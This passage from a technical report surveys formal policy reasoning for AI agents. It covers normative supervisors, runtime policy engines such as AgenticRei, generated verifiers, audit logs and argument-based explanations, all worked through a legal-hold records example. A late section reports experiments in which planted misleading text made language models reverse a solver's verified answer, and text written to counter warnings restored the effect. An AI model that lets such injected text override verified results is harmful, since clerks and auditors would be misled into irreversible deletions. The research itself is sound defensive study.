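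The evidence for curtailment is mainly formal arguments, a prototype and invented scenarios. Kollingbaum and colleagues implemented it as a short logic program and were exploring its use in combat and disaster relief, while the 2009 article used a simplified evacuation scenario. The survey's criteria for choosing a method include expressiveness, guarantees and running time, but not how well the method worked in an organisation. Newer research continues to add methods, such as those in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2025), which aim to preserve the most important and relevant norms when several conflict. Joyce names safety monitoring as one use.

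### Agents with goals of their own

An agent may understand a norm and still want something else. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes agents built from four sets of rules, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, where intentions are things the agent decided earlier. Starting from its observations, the agent applies the rules in order of rank, much as in prioritised default logic. It always applies belief rules first, because an agent that let desires override beliefs would be thinking wishfully. The order of the other three sets determines the agent's type.

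Suppose the overnight program is such an agent. It has an obligation to keep held records, a desire to free disk space, and an intention to delete this record at midnight, which it formed before the hold.

| Order after beliefs | Type | What happens to the held record |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, intentions, desires | Social | The agent keeps it |
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Social and stable | The agent deletes it |
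| Desires, obligations, intentions | Selfish | The agent deletes it |

Broersen and colleagues classify the first two agents as social because obligations override desires in both. But the second agent sticks to its plans, so it destroys evidence under a plan that was harmless when the agent made it. A company using this design would have to make the agent reconsider its intentions whenever a legal hold arrived.

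The agent's type does not settle the conflict between r1 and r2, since both are obligations. In the simple version of BOID, the designer gives each rule its own rank. In the full version, the agent constructs several complete extensions before a separate component selects one, because later consequences can matter more than the original conflict. For example, an agent deciding whether to neglect a trivial task should take into account that it would then have to tell someone, and that failing to do so would make it seem unreliable. The duty to tell counsel under r4 could affect the decision to delete in the same way.

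Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, object that the original architecture leaves the reasons for a ranking implicit. Their version, BOID*, adds rules that run from a purpose to an act, such as "in order to save a life, you ought to help the drowning child". For the records policy, one rule could require the company to keep the record in order to preserve evidence, and another could require it to delete the record in order to limit the data it stores. A log would then show which purposes the agent compared, but someone still has to decide that preserving evidence matters more.

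### Stakeholders who disagree

BOID resolves conflicts inside one agent. The Jiminy advisor, which Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and colleagues presented in full in 2023, is a component that advises a machine whose stakeholders have different norms. These might be its manufacturer, its users and the law. Each stakeholder has a separate set of norms, from which Jiminy constructs arguments about what the machine should do. If they conflict, it tries three methods in order:

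1. It examines how the stakeholders' arguments attack one another, which may already settle the matter.
2. It combines their norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
3. If the conflict remains, it applies rules that determine which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context.

Suppose the records office argues for deleting a held record and the legal department argues against it. The records office also has a rule that a sealed copy of every record goes to the archive when the account closes, and the legal department has a rule that a hold on the original lapses once a sealed copy exists. Together, the two departments' rules support an argument that the company may delete the original, though neither department's rules settle the dispute alone. Without the rules about sealed copies, a rule for the third step could give the legal department priority while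 a lawsuit is pending.

This order has a clear advantage over an immediate ranking, because a department loses on authority only after the arguments have failed to produce an agreement. But combining norms can produce results that no stakeholder intended. For example, the legal department may have written its rule about sealed copies with a different archive in mind. The company should therefore show each department the arguments that use its norms, at least when those arguments lead to an irreversible act.

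### Breaches as signals for reform

Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation of a norm and distinguish four types, which they separate from unintentional breaches. Applied to clerks in the records office, their scheme gives these responses:

| What the clerk did | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quietly deleted a held record to save time | Direct disobedience | A sanction and an audit |
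| Deleted a held file that was spreading malware when counsel could not be reached | Justified exception | The company waives the sanction but records the breach |
| Openly refused to delete old records, argued that r1 harms customers, and accepted the penalty | Civil disobedience | A sanction, and a record for those who review r1 |
| Boasted of ignoring r1 and gave no reason | Trolling | A sanction, with no effect on reform |
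| Deleted a record without knowing about the hold | Unintentional breach | Usually a milder response, and better information for staff |

The scheme is useful for an audit. It separates the norms from the enforcement policy, so waiving a sanction does not erase the breach. Every observed event becomes a case, each breach gets exactly one type, and any later change of type stays on record. If a clerk's claim fails the check against the evidence, the case normally counts as direct disobedience.

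Civil disobedience is the only type of breach that leads to a review of the norm itself, which seems too narrow for policies with unresolved conflicts. When a clerk breaches r1 or r2 because nobody has ranked them, the scheme treats the breach as unintentional if the clerk offers the conflict as an excuse, and may waive the sanction if the clerk offers it as a justification. In both cases, r1 and r2 are not referred to the people who could rank them, although this breach is better evidence of a faulty policy than one clerk's protest. The company could close the gap by also reviewing every clause that conflicts with another and every clause for which it repeatedly waives sanctions.

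Slavkovik and colleagues also model how an agent decides to disobey. The agent compares its options in pairs and adds up the weights for and against each. In their example, activists post images that a platform bans, including some that teach people to examine themselves for breast cancer. The weights against obeying add up to 5 and those in favour to 4, so the agent protests openly. One more point for avoiding a ban would make the totals equal, and the model would no longer rule out obeying. The weights are illustrative, and the paper contains no empirical evaluation. Slavkovik and colleagues considered one but thought they would learn no more about the scheme's weaknesses from a toy system in a narrow domain than from conceptual analysis.

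## Formal policy rules applied to AI agents

A company can apply formal rules to an AI agent at three points, even though the agent's behaviour is learned rather than written as a list of rules. During training, a reasoner can penalise the agent each time it breaks a norm. While the agent works, a program can check each action, such as a command to delete a record, before it takes effect. A program can also check the finished answer, such as an email telling a customer what happened to her data. Only the first two methods can protect a record that must be kept, because the agent may already have deleted it by the time the answer is finished.

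### Training with a normative supervisor

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues connected such an agent to a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic, which they call a normative supervisor. They chose this logic because it is fast enough to use and easily accommodates changes to the norms. The supervisor works in four steps:

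1. A labelling function turns the current state into atoms, such as the positions of nearby objects.
2. The supervisor adds the norms, plus strict rules under which the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent chooses the most rewarding of the rest.

If every action breaks a norm, a "lesser evil" module scores the actions by how much of the normative system they violate and recommends only the least bad. In a longer 2022 article, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues want the agent to handle such situations, as well as apparent contradictions between ethical requirements. However, a conflict between norms that have no ranking would probably never reach this module, because the logic derives no duty either way and both actions look compliant.

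*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the same reasoner during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever the reasoner proves its action is forbidden, and it learns to avoid penalties while pursuing its ordinary goal. The size of the penalty does not affect which strategies count as most compliant. In one of the two training methods, a separate weight sets how much reward the agent gives up for compliance.

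The test was a small version of the game Pac-Man, on a grid of 15 cells with one ghost. The agent gains 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, it can also eat the ghost for another 200 points. No norm forbids this directly. One norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent, a second says that eating a person does not count as benevolent, and a third says that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

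| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| With penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| With penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the agent play very badly, because the agent had never learned to win without the forbidden move. The paper compares this to a car that discovers only on arrival that its route crosses private land. Penalties in training let the agent plan ahead, but it still ate about one ghost in every seven games. Combining the supervisor with the penalties worked best, with a single accidental violation when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as Pac-Man ate the pellet.

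In a larger maze with two ghosts, the same combination reduced the number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.67 to 0.02, and the average score fell by about a fifth. A stricter training method, which gave the norms absolute priority over the score, produced an agent that stayed at its starting point, where it could not violate any norms. An agent trained on r2 alone could also comply by never deleting a record.

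The paper's next set of norms permitted eating blue ghosts but still prohibited eating orange ones. The supervised agent ate blue ghosts again and left the orange ones alone. The agent trained with penalties still avoided both after training under the new norms, because its input counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. Once the input included colour, it ate blue ghosts again, but it also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. A company that amends its policy can therefore expect a supervisor to apply the change at once, while a trained agent needs more training and an input that distinguishes the cases the new policy treats differently.

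The method also handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly. Suppose an agent can keep a held record, delete it and tell counsel, or delete it without telling counsel. The duty to keep the record, combined with the strict rule that the agent can take only one action, forbids both deletions. Strict rules defeat defeasible ones, so r4 has no effect and both deletions incur the same penalty. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapt a different technique, taken from safe reinforcement learning. They report that it captures contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and temporal duties in case studies.

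### AgenticRei

A company that rents a language model usually cannot train it in this way, but it can check the model's actions. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe AgenticRei, a prototype that decides outside the language model whether a tool call or a message to another agent may proceed. They cite a joint advisory from American and allied security agencies that recommends evaluating policy at every call instead of only at start-up. AgenticRei handles each action in three steps:

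1. **Extract.** A program intercepts the action after the agent framework has checked its format and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. It also discards any credentials whose issuer the policy does not trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A logic engine compares these facts with the policy and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". It returns "default-deny" if no rule matches, and also after a timeout or an internal error.
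3. **Apply.** The surrounding software either runs the action or blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent. If a duty comes with the permission, the software adds it to the result and registers a deadline.

In one of the paper's examples, an organisation forbids the export of regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority that the policy names. A third statement, a meta-policy, ranks the permission above the prohibition. Suppose an agent in the records office tries to send customer data to an outside consultant:

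| Request | Rules that match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated data, credential from the named authority | Both, and the meta-policy ranks the permission higher | Permit |
| Regulated data, no credential or one from another issuer | The prohibition | Prohibit |
| Unregulated data | Neither | Default-deny |

The last result may surprise whoever wrote the policy. The permission covers only regulated data, so the harmless export fails until someone adds a rule that permits it.

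Another example involves dispensations, rules that waive a duty. A payments agent may not make a high-value payment without approval from the treasury. If it has approval, the engine permits the payment and attaches a duty to file a report with the financial authorities within 15 days. A dispensation waives this duty if the recipient is legally exempt. One meta-policy ranks the dispensation above the duty, and another ranks the permission for approved payments above the ban.

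The records policy only partly fits this design. The company could write r1 as a permission to delete the records of closed accounts, r2 as a prohibition that outranks it, and r3 as a permission that outranks r2. But r1 is a duty, and if the agent never tries to delete anything, the engine has no action to intercept and can't detect the breach. r4 also fits poorly, because the duties in the examples follow from actions that the engine permits, while the duty to tell counsel follows from the deletion of a held record, which the engine would have blocked. If someone deletes the record by another route, a different program has to trigger that duty.

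In preliminary measurements on a single host, a decision took under 10 milliseconds end to end, including less than one for the logic. That is fast enough to check every tool call. The rest of the evidence comes from worked examples, not a field trial. The prototype simulates credential checks by matching the issuer's name and does not verify signatures. It issues duties reliably but can only monitor whether the agent fulfils them, through deadlines and later audits. Joshi and colleagues add that the policy language, Rei, currently lacks a tool for finding conflicts before a policy goes live.

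### XACML, Rego and Cedar

Many companies already use policy engines for access control. XACML is an older standard for such policies, Rego is the language of the engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), and Cedar is a newer policy language. Joshi and colleagues describe how each settles conflicts. Assume again that r1 and r3 are permissions and r2 is a prohibition:

| System | What decides a conflict | Held record | Released record |
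|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | A combining algorithm for each set of policies | Depends on the algorithm | Depends on the algorithm |
| Rego in OPA | The order in which OPA loads groups of policies | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |
| Cedar | A prohibition always beats a permission | Keep | Keep |
| AgenticRei | A named priority between two rules | Keep | Delete |

Cedar gives the right answer for the held record without ranking the rules. But r3 can never override r2, so the policy writer would have to add "unless counsel has released the hold" to r2.

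Joshi and colleagues claim that these engines mostly cannot express the governance rules in their examples. That claim is too strong if it concerns verdicts. A policy author can use an ordinary condition to forbid the export of regulated data unless the request includes a credential from a particular issuer. A Rego author can also write the exception into the rules, so that load order does not matter. In both cases the exception is folded into the rule, as in the example discussed earlier, so there is no separate priority for an auditor to inspect or a higher authority to control.

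The claim about duties also needs qualifying. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that XACML has obligations, though only as instructions to the software that enforces the decision, and that a Rego author can write a second rule to check whether the agent has logged an action. They object that neither tracks a duty until someone fulfils it. But AgenticRei does this tracking in a separate component, and a company could presumably connect a similar one to an XACML engine.

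Their last argument is that an ontology lets one rule cover a whole category. If the ontology says that a genetic test result is a kind of health information, AgenticRei automatically applies a ban on reading health information to such results. In their account, a Rego or Cedar author has to list every type by hand, and a forgotten type remains unprotected. Software that labels each resource with all its broader categories before the check would have much the same effect, but someone would have to build and maintain it. AgenticRei therefore mainly makes policies easier to maintain and explain, and does little to change which actions they allow or block.

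### Verifiers generated from a policy

AgenticRei needs someone to write its rules. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to turn each rule of a written policy into a verifier, a small program that checks whether the agent follows the rule. For example, one rule in the shop policy of τ²-bench requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment method. When the agent calls the tool that cancels an order, the verifier compares the refund target in the call with the payment method mentioned earlier in the conversation. If they differ, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

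Other verifiers run alongside the agent's reasoning and interrupt it only when they find a violation. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution. Each verifier can also return "unknown" if it lacks a value it needs, and the agent then continues as if there were no verifier.

On the shop tasks, the verifiers raised the average success rate of the model Qwen3-30B from 34.21 to 44.74 per cent. These verifiers included extra rules that the researchers had added after studying the agent's mistakes. The results for τ²-bench's telecom tasks separate the contributions:

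| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No verifiers | 32.17% |
| Verifiers from the policy | 42.11% |
| Plus rules from earlier mistakes | 71.10% |
| Plus a check that the agent made every call the task needs | 87.70% |

The written policy alone accounted for less than a fifth of the total gain. For instance, the policy allowed the agent to add "at most" two gigabytes of data, while the benchmark required exactly two. The researchers could correct such mismatches because the benchmark had known answers. A company would instead need someone who knows what its policy was intended to mean.

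Bhat and colleagues also tested the third place for a check, the finished answer. With the same verifiers and up to four attempts, checking intermediate steps rather than only the result raised accuracy from 88.8 to 97.9 per cent on maze puzzles and from 64.0 to 76.5 per cent on a code-writing task. A final check is at least safe in these tasks, because a rejected answer only leads to another attempt. It also suits replies to customers, which a program can hold back until they pass.

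### Rules in the prompt or outside the model

The easiest alternative is to put the policy in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" policy, which can guide a model but does not enforce anything. Writing the prompt's rules in formal notation does not change this. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) translated accounting rules into a logical notation and gave them to an agent that answers financial questions. This raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, but no program checked the answers against the rules.

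Giving an agent the policy text can greatly reduce forbidden tool calls. *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 made such calls in 98.5 per cent of test episodes designed to provoke them when it had not seen the policy, and in 14.77 per cent when it had. When a specially trained guard checked the calls, the figure was 8.22 per cent. The guard was a language model, not a logic engine. An older guard model let through 32.52 per cent, so an external check can prevent fewer violations than a good model that has read the policy.

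The effect of policy text also varies between models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested agents that respond to security incidents and found that the same text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deterministic enforcement reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the agents covered.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of policy text with fixed rules. Agents received the airline policy from τ²-bench and, in half the runs, four short programs were added that read the database and could reject a tool call. With the programs, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and the gain was nearly the same when the test was repeated with three times as many runs. The success rate of GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody has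 repeated that test. In 78 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's failures without the programs, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

Almost all of the improvement came from one program, which checked whether the customer was entitled to cancel. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A program for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so a badly written one produces the same errors every time. The extra programs brought no gain on the shop tasks, where the tools already enforce most of the rules.

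Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The programs also explained each rejection, so some of the gain may come from the explanations. *AgentLTL* (2026), which uses temporal logic to check the order of an agent's steps, found that the type of intervention also matters. Blocking a call and warning the agent improved compliance for five of seven models, while ending the run after a violation was the worst setting for four of them.

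### A valid proof from a wrong fact

All these systems apply rules to facts that something else supplies. Suppose an agent's extractor reads the legal department's emails and labels Brandt's record "not on hold" because the hold notice gives her customer number instead of her name. The engine receives only the fact that the account is closed, so it validly derives the duty to delete, and the company destroys evidence. A faster or formally verified engine would reach the same result.

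Default-deny does not prevent this. AgenticRei refuses an action if no rule permits it, but here a rule permits deleting the records of closed accounts, and the engine cannot distinguish a hold missing from its data from no hold. The company can protect itself by adding a condition to the permission, such as "a lookup in the hold register today found no hold". If the lookup fails, no rule permits the deletion and the engine blocks it. The drawback is that the company cannot delete any of these records while the register is unavailable.

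Several of the other systems let the action through when something goes wrong. Bhat and colleagues' verifiers abstain if a value is missing, and Reddy and colleagues' programs allow the call if they crash. The checker in *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model that follows the agent through a fixed workflow, does the same. This keeps a customer-service agent working, but it is the wrong default for an irreversible deletion.

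The source of each fact matters more than the choice of logic. In one airline task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation. The program that reads the booking from the database led to the right outcome in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. The refund verifier is more vulnerable to false information because it takes the original payment method from the conversation. If the agent has accepted a customer's false claim about which card she used, the refund card matches the card she named, and the refund goes to the wrong card.

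Measured extraction errors are low so far. Bhat and colleagues found 5 wrong values among about 12,000 maze positions, none among 398 values taken from users' messages, and none among 14,587 tool calls. The tool-call result is unsurprising, since a program reads the arguments of a call directly, and it doesn't show that what the agent wrote in those arguments is true. Interpreting a message is also much harder than copying a phone number from it, for example when deciding whether "fine to let that one go" releases a legal hold.

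An auditor needs the value the engine received and its source to find a wrong label later. AgenticRei's log stores attribute names but not their values, so an auditor could tell from it that the engine had checked the record's hold status, but not that the status was wrong.

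## Arguments as explanations and audit records

An auditor who asks why a program kept or deleted a record needs more than the name of the winning clause, and more than a log without attribute values, like AgenticRei's. To check how a program resolved a conflict between clauses, she has to establish:

- which rules applied and which did not
- which facts the program assumed, and where it got them
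- which rule lost, and why
- which version of the rules, the ranking and the software the program used
- whether the same inputs produce the same result again

### A record of one decision

Suppose a customer called Costa closed his account on 2 March 2026 and counsel placed his record on hold a week later. When the overnight program reached the record on 14 April, it could have logged this:

| Item | Entry |
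|---|---|
| Question | Must the company delete record 4471? (14 April 2026, 02:00) |
| Facts found | c: closing date 2 March, from the accounts database, received 2 March |
| | h: hold notice of 9 March, from the hold register, received 9 March |
| Facts not found | g: no release for record 4471 in the release system at 02:00 |
| Applicable rules | r1 (Records Policy 3.1), for O d |
| | r2 (Legal Hold Procedure 2.2), for O ¬d |
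| Inapplicable rule | r3 (Legal Hold Procedure 2.5), because g is missing |
| Losing rule | r1, by the entry r2 > r1, which the head of legal approved on 12 January 2026 |
| Conclusions | +∂ O ¬d, −∂ O d |
| Action | The program kept the file |
| Version | Hash of the rule base; name and version of the reasoner; ambiguity blocking, team defeat |

The log shows that r1 applied but was overridden, and that r3 never applied. If counsel had in fact released the hold, the auditor would know to look for the mistake in the release system rather than the ranking.

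She reruns the reasoning herself by loading the archived rules and facts into the same version of the reasoner. The proof conditions are public, so she can also use a program that the company did not write. A different result means that the log is incomplete, someone has altered it, or one of the programs has a bug. The same result shows only that the conclusion follows from what the log contains.

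### Explaining why a rule lost

Published definitions of an explanation tend to include less than this. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) includes the norms behind an accepted argument and an argument that defends it, along with the most relevant principles and the priorities among them. Di Florio and colleagues define an explanation as a smallest set of arguments that makes the conclusion acceptable. In their example, someone holds a credit licence but is insolvent, and the law bans insolvent people from credit activities. The explanation of why this person is banned includes the insolvency but not the licence.

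Both definitions select only arguments on the winning side. For Costa's record they would return the hold and r2, which is enough for a clerk who wants to know what to do. An auditor also needs the argument from r1, since she could not otherwise tell whether the program had evaluated it.

Someone who asks why the company kept a record often means why it did not delete it. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call the accepted outcome the fact and the rejected alternative the foil. Their method has three steps:

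1. Collect the accepted arguments that defend the fact.
2. Collect the arguments that attack the foil and that the accepted arguments do not counter.
3. Answer with whatever the two collections have in common.

Let A, B and C again be the arguments from r1, r2 and r3. After counsel releases the hold, C attacks B and B attacks A. Suppose a clerk asks why the company must delete the record rather than keep it. C is in both collections because it defends A and attacks B, so the answer is that counsel has released the hold.

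The method works less well for Costa's record. Since r2 outranks r1, nothing attacks B, so B has no defenders and the first collection is empty. Borg and Bex show that the two collections share an element in almost all situations, but this is an exception. The program can still use the second collection, which contains B, to report that the record is on hold. But it applied the ranking when it worked out which attacks succeed, so the graph does not contain the entry r2 > r1, and the log has to store it separately.

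A program can also find the foil without help, because the framework records which arguments conflict. Borg and Bex illustrate their definitions with an adjusted version of a system that helps the Netherlands Police identify fraudulent webshops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, unless the complainant retracts it, and the retraction does not count if the police know the shop's owner. There can therefore be several reasons why a shop is not labelled fraudulent, and an officer may want to know about only one of them.

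### Disputes and dialogues

Prakken and Sartor use disputes as proofs, and both the losing argument and the ranking appear in them as moves. If the proponent argues for keeping Costa's record, the opponent can cite only r1, and the proponent answers with r2 > r1. After a release, the opponent could cite r3 and its priority over r2, and the proponent would lose. If the opponent has several objections, the dispute becomes a tree, and the proponent needs an answer on every branch. Borg and Bex mention that Fan and Toni use such dispute trees as explanations.

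A dialogue can also aim to inform someone rather than defeat an opponent. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes such a dialogue with four moves: query, support, refute and understand. The person asks about a decision, the program supports it with an argument, and either side can object. The dialogue ends when the person says she understands, even if she still disagrees.

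Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every completed dialogue succeeds, but their definition of success assumes that the person adopts as many of the program's arguments as she needs to derive the decision. The theorem therefore does not show that real people would understand the decision. The dialogues can also be too long. In simulations between two programs, those over the largest rule bases ran to as many as 556 moves, which no auditor would read for one file. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) identifies complexity as a major concern about such explanations and suggests offering them at several levels of detail. The company could first show "kept because of the hold of 9 March" and provide the full dispute on request.

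### Explanations that survive new facts

Costa's record gives a correct reason for keeping the file, but a release would overturn it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022) introduced the stable normative explanation, a set of facts that still supports a conclusion when other facts are added. They start with a set of rules R and a ranking > of those rules, but no facts. A set of facts F explains a conclusion if F is consistent, F, R and > together prove the conclusion, and no rule in R concludes any fact in F or its opposite. F is stable if the theory (F′, R, >) still proves the conclusion for every consistent set F′ that includes F and contains only facts that meet this last condition.

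For r1, r2 and r3 with their usual ranking, the results are:

| Facts | Duty | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| c | Delete | No, a hold would reverse it |
| c, ¬h | Delete | Yes |
| c, h | Keep | No, a release would reverse it |
| c, h, ¬g | Keep | Yes |
| c, h, g | Delete | Yes |

In the first row the program has only failed to find a hold, while in the second it has confirmed that none exists. Both lead to deletion, so they are easy to confuse without the definition. A company could let the program delete a file only when the explanation is stable, which would force the program to check the hold register first.

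Negative facts like ¬g need a date. If counsel releases the hold on 15 April, the release contradicts ¬g instead of adding to it, and the definition covers only additions. The fact should therefore read "no release by 02:00 on 14 April".

Stability is hard to judge by inspection. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues list a credit licence as a stable reason for permission to engage in credit activities. But they also include a ban on people who become insolvent, and their printed ranking does not place the licence above that ban, so an unpaid debt would seem to block the permission. In their version of the example, Di Florio and colleagues explicitly rank the ban above the licence and classify the licence as unstable.

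A program can check whether an explanation is stable, but not always quickly. Deciding stability is co-NP-complete, and deciding instability is NP-complete. With 20 open facts, a checker can add each one as true, add it as false or leave it out, which makes 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. An auditor can easily verify a claim of instability from one set of added facts that overturns the conclusion, but no comparably short proof of stability is known for rule bases in general.

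Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues also define a weaker property, deontic stability, which is tested by adding only duties and permissions. It matters when a policy depends on outside law. Under Australian law, for example, whether someone may withhold information about an old conviction can depend on whether another statute requires or permits the recipient to obtain it.

### Studies with lawyers and other users

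The most relevant study of legal users is *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023). It describes a program for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. A user answers questions about a case, such as whether the defendant had access to a lawyer. The program uses these factors to decide the legal issues and then the verdict, printing a fixed sentence at each step.

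The program matched the court's decision in 97 per cent of 40 cases. Ten of these had already been used to evaluate an earlier version. Of the 30 new cases, the program got 29 right, including all 15 in which the court found no violation, although that is also its default answer. The researchers entered the factors by hand from published judgments, which judges write to justify a decision they have already made. The figure is therefore better evidence of how well the program gets from factors to a verdict than of whether someone could establish the factors beforehand.

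The lawyers tested a different program, which advises whether an application is admissible. Three lawyers tried a first version, and two of them found its justifications sensible. Fourteen lawyers then tried a web version, and most agreed that the explanations justified the result and were easy to understand. These questionnaire answers are encouraging, but there was no comparison group. One lawyer asked for references to the most important cases. Collenette and colleagues suggest attaching the relevant clause or case to each condition, and an isomorphic rule base already has such links.

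Vasileiou and colleagues did have a comparison group. They asked 97 people to find out why a household robot had lost its internet connection. One group received a single explanation, and the other could choose follow-up questions from a list of four:

| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
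| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap in comprehension is large, but people who asked questions also received more information, so a longer single explanation might have narrowed it. The last two rows are even weaker evidence, because participants chose how much to ask, and the more attentive ones may have asked more.

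Experts' time limits the size of such studies. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians each spent about an hour and a half on ten cases with three kinds of explanation. For an audit, the most useful experiment would give people a mix of right and wrong decisions and measure how many errors they caught with each kind of explanation. Neither Collenette and colleagues nor Vasileiou and colleagues measured this.

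### Proofs and later justifications

If the overnight program deletes a file only when the engine proves a duty to delete it, the proof is the reason for the deletion. Other systems decide first and produce a justification afterwards. Rationale extraction, for example, picks out passages of a text to explain a classifier's prediction. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (2026) tested this on predictions of human rights violations. The experts' disagreement is hard to interpret, because the classifier may not have relied on the extracted passages, or it may have relied on them even though they were poor grounds for the prediction.

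The same doubt applies when language models explain their answers. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a biased prompt pushed models towards a wrong answer, and the models defended that answer without mentioning the bias.

A justification in the form of an argument may still not be the reason the agent acted. Without a ranking, r1 supports deleting a held record and r2 supports keeping it, so a program that looks for a supporting clause after the event will find one whatever the agent did. An auditor can test for this by reversing r2 > r1 in a copy of the system and running Costa's case again. The copy will now delete the file if the logged proof controls the decision. If it still keeps the file, the decision depended on something else.

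### When a language model retells the result

Even if a proof determines the decision, a clerk may see only a language model's summary of the proof. Huang and Deng divide such a system into three steps: a model translates the question into logic, a solver decides it, and a model reports the answer. A checker can independently verify the solver's result, but this check does not cover the report the user reads. Huang and Deng call this unchecked step the narration gap.

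Researchers gave five small open models a verified answer to a yes-or-no logic problem and asked them to report it. Under neutral conditions, four models always reported it correctly, and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 trials. When the researchers planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside it, the models gave the opposite answer in 61 per cent of trials. A prompt warning them about untrusted text reduced this to 14 per cent, but text written to counter the warning raised it again, to 43 per cent in one variant.

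In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A monitor that compares only the repeated result with the solver's output would miss these reversals. Huang and Deng did not test any current frontier models, which may well resist such text better.

A records agent handles a lot of text written by outsiders. Costa's file might contain a letter from him claiming that the dispute is over, and if a model processes that letter while summarising the proof, its summary for the clerk could state that the company may delete the record. Huang and Deng recommend computing the final answer directly from the solver's result, without the model. For the records policy, a template could print "Keep the record: the hold of 9 March (r2) outranks the deletion rule (r1)", much as Collenette and colleagues' program prints a fixed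 sentence for each step. Vasileiou and colleagues instead propose using language models to make their formal arguments easier to read, which would again allow the explanation to differ from the proof.

Huang and Deng acknowledge that the experiment, which counted only complete reversals, does not capture partial distortions. Partial distortions could matter just as much in a policy with several kinds of verdict. For example, if a hold is in dispute, the engine might derive neither a duty to delete the record nor a duty to keep it. Telling a clerk "The policy does not require you to keep this record" would then be accurate, but the clerk would probably take it as permission to delete.

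### Errors that a correct record can contain

Costa's record could pass every check and still be wrong if counsel had sent the chat message "fine to let that one go" on 10 April and the encoder should have counted it as a written release. The log entry showing no release in the release system would still be accurate. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to read the clause and know that the message exists.

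False facts are just as hard to detect from the log alone. The one new case that Collenette and colleagues' program got wrong was *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, and they traced the error to a single factor they had entered incorrectly. The step-by-step explanation made the error easy to trace, but they knew which case to check because the court had already published its decision. A company has no published rulings to check its deletions against, so its auditors would have to compare the logged facts for a sample of decisions with the original emails, notices and register entries.

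## The cost and reliability of formalising policy text

The records policy has only four clauses, but a large company may have hundreds of pages of policy to translate into rules, and a mistranslated rule affects every decision that relies on it.

### How long the work takes

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, gives an anecdotal rate of four to five pages of legal text a day for a proficient coder and describes the burnout rate as very high. At this rate, one person needs 100 to 125 working days, or about half a year, to encode a 500-page policy set. Having two people encode every page independently, so that the company can compare their versions, doubles the work.

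Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, also call the rate anecdotal, but cite an experiment on legal coding as confirming it. They work with an expert encoding of part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which regulates how phone companies treat their customers. The encoding uses 69 atoms and 52 rules for three paragraphs on complaints. An earlier study of the same encoding counted 65 atoms and 36 rules, so people can disagree even about the size of a finished rule base.

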